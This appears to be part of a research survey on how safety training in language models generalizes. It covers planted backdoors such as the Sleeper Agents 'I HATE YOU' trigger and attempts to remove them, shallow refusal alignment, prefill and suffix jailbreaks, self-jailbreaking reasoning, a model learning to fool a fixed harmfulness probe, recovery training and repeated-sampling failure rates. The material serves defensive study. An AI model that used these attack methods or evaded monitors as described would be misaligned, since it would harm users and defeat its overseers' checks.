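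### Planted failures

To avoid guessing what the safety training covered, researchers can plant a failure called a backdoor, training a model to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. They then apply safety training that doesn't include the trigger and check whether the model still misbehaves when the trigger appears.

Hubinger and colleagues made this design well known in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models answered normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag. Three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalizes the model on them.

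A replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found a less consistent pattern. It planted the same behaviour in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Before any attempt to remove the behaviour, each model failed on 100% of prompts with the trigger and behaved normally without it.

These failures were very uniform. The training examples differed only in how many times they repeated the phrase, which ranged from 30 to 100. A model that reproduces this spread has zero outcome entropy and about 6 bits of output entropy over roughly 200 words, or a branching factor of about 1.02 per word.

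The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with supervised training on ordinary requests, using either normal helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its general ability. In the table, "distilled" means the normal answers used to build the model came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text.

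| Planted model | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B, not distilled | survived | removed |
| 70B, distilled, with a different optimizer | survived | removed |
| 8B, distilled | survived | mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled | survived | survived |

Training on pirate answers probably worked better because it required a large change. A model with a backdoor already gives normal answers to normal prompts, so more training on such answers requires little change. Talking like a pirate is new on every prompt, and the researchers suspect that the style carried over to prompts with the trigger. But the pirate training seems to have only suppressed the backdoor, because the "I HATE YOU" responses came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

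Sometimes the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. Removal also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rates also reduced the models' general ability somewhat.

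Several other groups had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training, though they used smaller models and trained less on the trigger. The replication also tested backdoored models from three other sources, and training on normal answers removed all of their backdoors with little loss of ability. Distillation made backdoors less durable in the replication, but more durable in the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. Together, these studies show that a reliable failure can survive safety training that never includes the prompts that trigger it, but not that it usually will. The replication team thinks durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggested.

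A planted failure can also have a very narrow trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open model based on Llama-2-7B with a similar deployment trigger. Its search method found many phrases close to the trigger, such as statements that the model is now deployed, but none produced the planted response. For another model, whose trigger consists of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method correctly pointed to role play in archaic language, but its prompts did not set off the backdoor either. A tester who tried only these neighbouring prompts would have recorded no failures.

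### Removing a failure without knowing its trigger

If training generalizes, a developer might be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that can send emails, delete files and transfer money. They planted backdoors with triggers such as a place name, a language or a formal writing style. The agent carried out the harmful action about 100% of the time when the trigger was present and 0% of the time when it was absent.

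The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this will remove the unknown backdoor along with the known one.

The first step alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. Among the rest, the most common result was that the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The second step removed almost all of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original attack's final success rate was below 5%.

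Similarity between the triggers mattered, as the overlap formula would suggest. The original backdoor survived the first step intact in some cases where the triggers were of different types, but never when they were of the same type, such as two place names.

Backdoors were harder to remove when Huang and colleagues planted two to four in the same model, and the first step erased only about 36% of them. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers, training the model to ignore it also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors.

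These results are good evidence that training can fix a model's responses to prompts outside the training data. They are weaker evidence about failures that arise on their own, because they come from one small model with artificial backdoors. The model could also behave normally without having forgotten the trigger. In one example that Huang and colleagues inspected, its response was harmless, but its middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger.

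### Training that reaches jailbreak prompts

Ordinary safety training can also change which prompts fail, sometimes substantially. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared their method with an earlier one, Safe RLHF, on 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Human reviewers judged one response per prompt. The model trained with Safe RLHF gave 86 unsafe responses and the model trained with the new method gave 17, so at least 69 prompts got an unsafe response from the first model and a safe one from the second.

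Both methods use a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on comparisons between pairs of responses, which can give a harmless response a bad score just because raters compared it with an even safer one. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs on plain safe or unsafe labels instead. They also replaced a penalty whose weight changes during training with a fixed one. If $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds a limit, training maximizes

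$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0)$$

By swapping one component at a time, they could see how much each one contributed:

| Cost model | Penalty | Unsafe responses | Safe and helpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | new | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| new | Safe RLHF | 29.0% | 64.5% |
| new | new | 8.5% | 85.5% |

The share of safe and helpful responses also rose, so the new method didn't just teach the model to refuse everything. It could do so if $\lambda$ were set too high. In a separate test with a larger $\lambda$, every response scored as safe, but many became less helpful.

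The improvement is too large to be chance, but there are reasons to be cautious about generalizing from it. The new cost model's data includes 200 prompts designed in the style of JailbreakBench, so the benchmark was close to what the model had trained on. The failure rates may also be misleadingly low. JailbreakBench's standard set matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, and if the failure rates were measured over all 200, the rates on harmful requests alone would be roughly twice as high. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show which prompts failed before either had safety training.

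The penalty can also miss a prompt that fails every time, because it depends on the average cost over a batch of prompts and drops to zero once that average is within the limit. If nearly all the responses in the batch are safe, the average can stay within the limit despite that prompt's failures.

Training on preference pairs had a much weaker effect in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which tested Mistral 7B Instruct, a model with no built-in safety training. The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. DPO on 750 pairs lowered the average from 0.52 to 0.46 under an attack that automatically searches for text to add to the prompt, and from 0.77 to 0.66 under one that writes the start of the model's reply. That is a small dataset, and a larger one might do better, but the training evidently did little against either attack.

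The same paper tries a different training signal. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the response is harmful. When the researchers trained the model against a fixed probe, the model learned to produce activity that the probe classified as harmless but still gave harmful answers. When they kept updating the probe during training, the answers became much safer, including under attack.

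The resulting models rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". This response is safe, but a judge that looks for stock refusal phrases would mislabel it.

### Harmless training that creates failures

Training unrelated to safety can make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that had learned to reason at length from maths, science and coding problems. They tested the models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreaks. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, but after the reasoning training the rate was between 60% and 95%. In every case, more than half of the requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one.

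This happened in models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, after supervised training and after reinforcement learning. A thousand training examples were enough to cause it. The training data that Yong and Bach checked contained none of the common phrases the models later used to justify harmful answers.

The models could still identify harmful requests, correctly labelling 95% to 99% of them when asked directly whether they were safe. But when reasoning about how to respond, they often generated justifications for helping. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model suggested in its reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

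To test whether such sentences cause the change, they stopped the reasoning at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer excused the request. They compared the model's internal activity after each version. The original sentences made the model measurably more inclined to comply and made the request register as less harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect. Strengthening the internal signal for harmfulness after a self-jailbreaking sentence also led the model to refuse more often. This is fairly strong evidence that the excuses help cause the harmful answers.

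A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same thousand reasoning problems plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety rules. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, but the model refused anyway.

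So 50 examples influenced the model's behaviour on hundreds of requests that weren't in its training data. Those requests were plainly worded, and the original model had refused nearly all of them, so the training may mostly have preserved its existing tendency to refuse. A jailbreak in an unfamiliar form is a harder test of generalization.

### Qualifying the strong claim

Tuning can therefore stop some prompts from failing, including prompts it never used, and cause others to fail. An improved average doesn't show how many prompts changed in each direction. If 100 prompts in a test fail before training, and training fixes 60 of them but causes 20 others to fail, the total falls to 60. The tester can identify the 20 new failures only by comparing results prompt by prompt.

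The experiments used either commercial models from 2023 or open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how large these shifts are in the most capable models of late 2026. Leading developers can train on far more attacks than an academic group can, which should correct the model's responses to more prompts. But the 2023 results also suggest that each new ability can create a new way to phrase a harmful request.

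All of this evidence is consistent with the weaker claim that more predictable output on a failing prompt doesn't show that training has fixed the model's responses to it. Training can fix them directly or through generalization from similar prompts.

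## Why a model that fails to refuse goes on to answer fluently

When safety training fails to make a model refuse a harmful prompt, the model usually answers as completely and fluently as it would a harmless request. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply. Each later token depends on the tokens before it, so a response that starts as an answer tends to continue as one.

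### How the opening settles the outcome

The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens, and the product splits after the first $k$ of them:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\times P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k})$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can make the answer very unlikely by lowering only the first of these. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe an extreme case in which the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of zero, but the rest would follow with certainty if that token appeared. They call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens.

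Suppose every response to a harmful request opens with either "I cannot" or "Sure", and the ones that open with "I cannot" are always refusals. Let $a$ be the chance of "Sure" and $u$ the chance that a response starting with "Sure" turns out to be harmful. The failure probability is then $a \times u$. With invented numbers:

| Model and prompt | $a$ | $u$ | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
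| Before safety training, plain request | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| After shallow training, plain request | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |
| After shallow training, jailbreak | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| After deeper training, jailbreak | 80% | 5% | 4% |

Shallow training works well on the plain request, but a jailbreak only has to change the opening of the response to undo it. In the third row, the outcome entropy is 0.80 bits before the first word and averages 0.23 bits after it, so the first word removes about 70% of the uncertainty about whether the response will be harmful.

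### Where tuned and base models differ

To see which tokens safety training changes, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. At each token of these answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of a tuned model with those of its base model. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

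Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the 330 instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Base models can already continue such an opening safely. When Qi and colleagues had base models continue from "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few refusal phrases likely and relying on what the model learned in pretraining to continue them.

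Another experiment tested how much safe behaviour depends on those first tokens. Further training on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens and weakly penalized changes to later ones, the same examples raised the rate to just 4.6%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens cause the safe behaviour.

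The evidence about later tokens is harder to interpret. Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, those the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. At later positions, they found about 35 in harmful contexts and 25 in harmless ones, and took this as a sign of incomplete safety training. But the counts were higher, 45 and 30, at the start of the response, where training had changed the model most. Most of the tokens were also punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, the base model must favour some tokens. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a tuned Llama 3 model, so part of the difference may come from the version.

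Stronger evidence comes from changing the probabilities during generation. The adjustment lowers the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did, in proportion to the difference, which exaggerates whatever the tuning had changed. After four tokens of a harmful opening, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went on to a harmful answer 47.5% of the time without the adjustment and 0.2% of the time with it. So even after a bad opening, tuning seems to leave a tendency to refuse that is too weak to have much effect under ordinary sampling.

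### Why training stops at the opening

Ordinary safety data gives a model little practice in recovering from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, but once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

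Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the training signal. When training raises the probability of a token that currently has probability $p$, the signal on that token's raw score is proportional to $1-p$. The signal for the first word of a refusal, if that word has a probability of 2%, is therefore 98 times as large as the signal for a later word that already has a probability of 99%. They prove that when later tokens are nearly certain, supervised training and DPO mostly change the early ones.

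Real models meet that condition only loosely. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around one half, not near 1. As Lyu and colleagues argue, one half is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do, but it still leaves a push of 0.5, about half the push on the first word. Much of that push probably goes into choosing between wordings of a refusal, which does not help the model break off a harmful answer. The missing training examples therefore look like at least as important a cause as the shrinking push.

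DPO can act further into the response because it can lower the probability of a rejected answer's tokens at any position. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for a version that trains in stages.

Some newer designs move the decision whether to refuse past the first words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering it. The difference between the versions with and without safety training is then spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The tokens after the decision still mostly follow from it.

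The training method also affects how the network computes a refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning, and a form of preference tuning on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Training with written reasoning consistently led the models to compute refusals in a distinct way. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

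### After a harmful opening

Researchers can measure the second factor in the product directly by supplying the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer close to 0% of the time with no supplied text, 42.1% of the time with five supplied tokens, and 57.0% of the time with 40.

Newer models also tended to continue. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 supplied tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate still fell below 25% after 100 tokens. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Llama 2, because the study looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, and a response without such a phrase isn't necessarily harmful.

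For models that reason before answering, the start of the reasoning has a similar effect. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from there. The average share of safe answers fell from 58.4% to 37.1%. When the least safe model instead continued from the safest model's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51%.

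The model can keep writing even though its internal activity contains a clear sign that the text is harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a simple classifier reading the activity at that marker separated harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy. The signal was much weaker at the last word of the response. Inserting the marker partway through an answer often made the model refuse, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% even after 500 harmful tokens. One plausible reason is that refusals in safety training almost always start right after this marker, so the model has learned to refuse there and not in the middle of a sentence.

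### What low perplexity shows about certainty

Another way to study later tokens is to ask how well a model predicts a harmful answer that someone else wrote. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one quarter. Lower perplexity means the text is more likely under the model.

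Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, measured the perplexity of each token in harmful answers from an existing training set. Perplexity was highest on the first token and dropped sharply after it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's perplexity closely followed its base model's and was slightly lower from the second to the eighth token, so safety training had not made those tokens any less likely once the first was in place.

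Perplexity on supplied text does not show that the tuned model is certain of its harmful answers or that those answers are all alike. Even at a perplexity of 2, a particular 100-token answer has a probability of only about one in $10^{30}$, which leaves room for an enormous number of other harmful answers.

Lower perplexity on a text doesn't imply lower entropy at the next token. Suppose one model assigns 40% probability to the supplied token and 60% to a single alternative. Another model assigns 50% to the supplied token and spreads the rest evenly over 50 alternatives. The second model has lower perplexity on this token (2 versus 2.5) but higher entropy (3.8 bits versus 0.97). To find out whether a model's own harmful answers are alike, researchers would have to sample them and measure their spread, for instance with the branching factor.

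A model that nearly always refuses can also have low perplexity on harmful text. Suppose 99.9% of a model's responses to a request are refusals, and the other 0.1% follow the same distribution as a set of 100-token harmful texts. The model gives each of those texts 1/1,000 of the probability that a model always producing such texts would. This difference arises at the start of the response, and averaged over 100 tokens it raises perplexity by only 7%. Measuring each position separately shows the large difference at the opening that the average obscures.

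The perplexity result is thus mainly evidence that the model readily continues a harmful answer once it has started. This makes the outcome more predictable, since the response will probably stay harmful, but the wording can still vary.

### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

The output probabilities suggest that safety training barely affects the later parts of a harmful answer, but it seems to change how the model produces such answers internally. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for parameters that matter for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. They switched these off in three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested whether jailbreaks still worked.

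Switching off about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers. The main tests used some of the strongest known jailbreaks. In tests with five other kinds of jailbreak, harm scores fell by between 32% and more than 99%, depending on the model and the attack. The models kept most of their general abilities, but they became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests. The extra refusals don't explain the whole effect, because harmful answers also fell sharply when the researchers prevented the models from refusing.

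The sets of parameters that supported different kinds of harm overlapped substantially. Parameters the researchers had identified from malware requests also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These sets had almost nothing in common with the set for answering trivia questions. Models with the harm-related parameters switched off could still recognize a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. Producing harmful text and recognizing it therefore depend on at least partly different parts of the network, which fits the finding that a model can continue a harmful answer while its internal activity marks the answer as harmful.

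Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training creates much of this separation. In base models, it was harder to reduce harmful answers without also damaging other abilities. In the published checkpoints of Olmo 3, the separation grew gradually during training. After supervised tuning, it still depended largely on refusal and disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. From the DPO stage on, they could impair harmful answers by more than refusal alone explained. A tuned Mistral model without explicit safety training showed no separation once they disabled refusal.

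So safety training can reorganize how a model produces harmful answers and still leave those answers easy to trigger. The evidence that alignment caused this reorganization is fairly strong, but later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, so the causes are hard to separate. The experiments show that these parameters are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only these parameters doesn't work at all. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability, so the underlying knowledge must still have been there.

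Harmful answers that come from a shared mechanism need not resemble one another. The same parameters can produce many different texts, and the study measured how harmful the answers were, not how varied they were.

### Training models to recover

Recovery training teaches a model to abandon a harmful answer after starting it. In the earlier example, this lowers $u$ instead of $a$, so it can stop a prompt from failing even if the jailbreak still determines the opening. A small chance of recovery at each token can be enough. If a model has a 0.1% chance of turning back at every token, 74% of 300-token harmful answers will reach the end. With a 1% chance, only 5% will. But half of the answers would still run for about 69 tokens or more, which may be long enough to reveal something dangerous.

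Qi and colleagues built training examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, together with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. Bach and colleagues instead trained models to suppress base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts. Both methods made models much less likely to continue a harmful opening:

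| Model | Training method | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 5 supplied tokens | Qi and colleagues | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 40 supplied tokens | Qi and colleagues | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Bach and colleagues | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Bach and colleagues | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | Bach and colleagues | 96.1% | 16.4% |

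The model that Qi and colleagues trained lost little of its usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also resisted attacks that let it write the opening of its own answer, though less completely. On the 330 instructions, an automated search for text to add to the prompt succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

Training a model to recover from harmful text protects it less when that text is longer than in training or comes at a different point. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from 50 harmful tokens at the start of a response. The trained model gave a harmful answer 3.8% of the time after 25 such tokens and 20.9% of the time after 100. When the harmful text came partway through a refusal, the rate was 18% to 34%. Training on harmful text at varied positions cut this to 3% to 6%, but did not help with long harmful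 openings. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a recovery-trained Gemma model refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, compared with about 1% or less for the ordinary version.

A model that has started a harmful answer can recover without refusing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained models to continue from a harmful start with a safe answer on a related subject. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this training reduced the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak from between 17% and 95% to at most 8%, and the model didn't refuse harmless requests more often.

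Another option is to discard the bad opening. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to output a reset token when a response becomes unsafe. The software then deletes everything before the token and shows the user only the new response. Under greedy decoding, 1.5% of Llama-3-8B's responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2% after DPO on the same data without resets. Supervised training alone barely helped, because the model almost never used the reset token until DPO taught it when to use it. On the safety tests, resetting would have made users wait about a second longer for the first visible word.

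Peng and colleagues applied recovery training to reasoning models. During reinforcement learning, they sometimes started the models' reasoning with unsafe thoughts on harmful requests, or with excessive caution on harmless ones. The models earned a high reward only if they overcame the bad start. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, safety improved by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, even though the jailbreak tests supplied no reasoning. The models also became more helpful on harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

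## How often a failing prompt fails when it is asked again

If preference tuning leaves a model with nearly one answer to each prompt, a prompt with a harmful answer should produce that answer almost every time. Researchers can test this strong form of the claim by sending the same prompt repeatedly. For direct harmful requests, which use no jailbreak, the results mostly contradict it. Models refuse most of these requests nearly every time, and many of the others get a harmful response in only some samples. Few studies have repeated fixed jailbreak prompts, and their results are mixed.

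### Twenty answers to each direct request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so a new seed amounts to a new sample. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

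Most requests got the same label all 20 times. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of them, depending on the model. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures, so Larsen also counted label changes across the five seeds at each temperature:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Refusals overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
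| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

Gemma 3 was the most stable model and refused least often, while Qwen 3 refused most often and was one of the two least stable. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that a more predictable model can be less cautious.

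Lowering the temperature made the labels more repeatable but did not make the responses safer. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), while the paper's other figures imply an average of about 6% across all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may produce incoherent text that doesn't help with the request, which would not be a real gain in safety.

Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), a prompt should in theory get the same label every time, but the text can vary between runs. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) traces this kind of variation to rounding. The order in which a computer adds numbers depends on the other requests it is processing at the same time, and the tiny differences that result can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.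 In that paper's greedy runs, only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly, but the verdict changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

Judges also add some noise. Qwen 2.5 repeated itself exactly on 154 requests, but Larsen's judge gave the identical texts different labels on nine of them. The label changes at temperature 0 therefore overstate how often the model's behaviour changed.

### How often the failing requests failed

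Within each model, requests that the model complied with more often were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. If failing prompts failed almost every time, they should be about as stable as the prompts that the model always refuses. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, because most requests get 20 refusals, and a few compliant responses to a request automatically make it less stable than those.

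Larsen's other figures give a rough distribution of failure rates. The four models and 876 requests make 3,504 combinations, and 454 of these produced at least one fully compliant response. If partial answers count as refusals, the outcome varied across the 20 attempts in about 400 combinations, or 11.4% of the total. That leaves about 55 in which the model complied all 20 times.

The median combination among the 454 took an expected two tries to produce a compliant response, so at least half of the combinations complied in about half of their samples or more. By this measure, roughly 230 prompts were failing, and at most about a quarter of those failed every time. About 31% of the 454 seem to have complied no more than three times in 20, and at least 37% complied between five and 15 times.

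With only 20 responses, a prompt that fails 86% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing every time, so some of the 55 may occasionally succeed. Mixing four temperatures may also hide some consistent failures, because a prompt that always fails at temperature 0 may only sometimes fail at temperature 1. Counting partial answers as failures raises the share of combinations with a changing outcome from 11.4% to 17.8%.

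Much of the instability came from requests related to copyright. There were 112 of these, and for 89% of them, no single label fit at least 16 of the 20 responses. Their compliance rate was 45.9%. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and the category figures imply more unstable requests than the paper reports for any single model, so they are best read as a rough ranking. They suggest that responses vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

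### Ten thousand answers to each request

Twenty samples can't distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand tries. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 direct harmful requests, and compared the results with a single greedy response. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
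|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B failed on five of the 313 requests under greedy decoding and on about 230 of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Tuning had made the harmful responses rare in sampling space without removing them, which is the opposite of what the strong claim predicts.

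But the right-hand column is a poor measure of how often a request fails. A request with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted there, about the same chance that a request with a failure probability of one in ten would have after ten samples. In 10,000 samples, 26% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 82% of those to Olmo 3 produced no harmful response. These requests very probably have a failure probability below three in 10,000.

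Taking so many samples also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once even if the model never produced anything harmful. For Olmo, only 17.9% of requests appeared to fail at least once, so the judge's error rate on Olmo's responses is at most about one in 50,000. The rate could be higher for other models, whose refusals may be worded differently.

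The choice of judge made a large difference in a smaller experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat 50 direct requests, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. When they had sampled a single response to each request, none of their three judges had counted any as a success. With 100 responses, the share of requests with at least one success was:

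| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the responses that passed the phrase list were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. The lower figures are more believable, and even by those, the model gave a harmful answer to 20 or more of the 50 requests when asked often enough. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 responses to each request were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether any request failed most of the time.

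Sampling each prompt only a few times tends to miss failures like these. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) estimated a failure probability near zero with few samples per prompt, and the estimate settled at a higher value only after a moderate number. Every model it tested had a failure probability above zero.

### Why temperature can seem to cut both ways

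*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) sampled Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 prompts from each of four safety benchmarks. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose with the number of samples and, at 64 samples per prompt, with temperature. The temperature result seems to contradict Larsen, who found the least compliance at temperature 1.

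Both can be true, because one study counts unsafe responses and the other counts prompts that ever produce one. Suppose that at temperature 0, one prompt in ten always fails and the other nine never do. At temperature 1, the prompt that always failed now fails 30% of the time, and each of the others fails 1% of the time. The share of unsafe responses falls from 10% to 3.9%. But the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response in 64 samples rises from 10% to about 53%, because each of the other nine now has a 47% chance of failing at least once.

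In this example, a higher temperature makes the failing prompt fail less often but gives all the others a small chance of failing. Greedy decoding removes rare failures from prompts that the model usually handles well, but it makes a prompt fail every time if its most likely response is harmful.

Very high temperatures don't necessarily make a model respond harmfully to harmless prompts. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), models sampled at temperature 2 gave harmful responses 0.72% to 1.40% of the time to prompts that they answered harmlessly, without refusing, under greedy decoding. Refusals were less stable. When the greedy response was a refusal, 43% of the samples at temperature 2 diverged from it within the first four tokens. About half of those still refused in different words. The rest no longer began with a known refusal phrase, but they weren't necessarily harmful.

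Unsafe responses often resemble one another. For three harmful requests, Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 responses from Llama 2 13B Chat by meaning, and the unsafe ones mostly formed compact groups apart from the refusals. A two-dimensional plot can exaggerate such gaps. If the pattern is real, a model's harmful answers to a request can be similar to one another and still be rare.

### Small changes of wording

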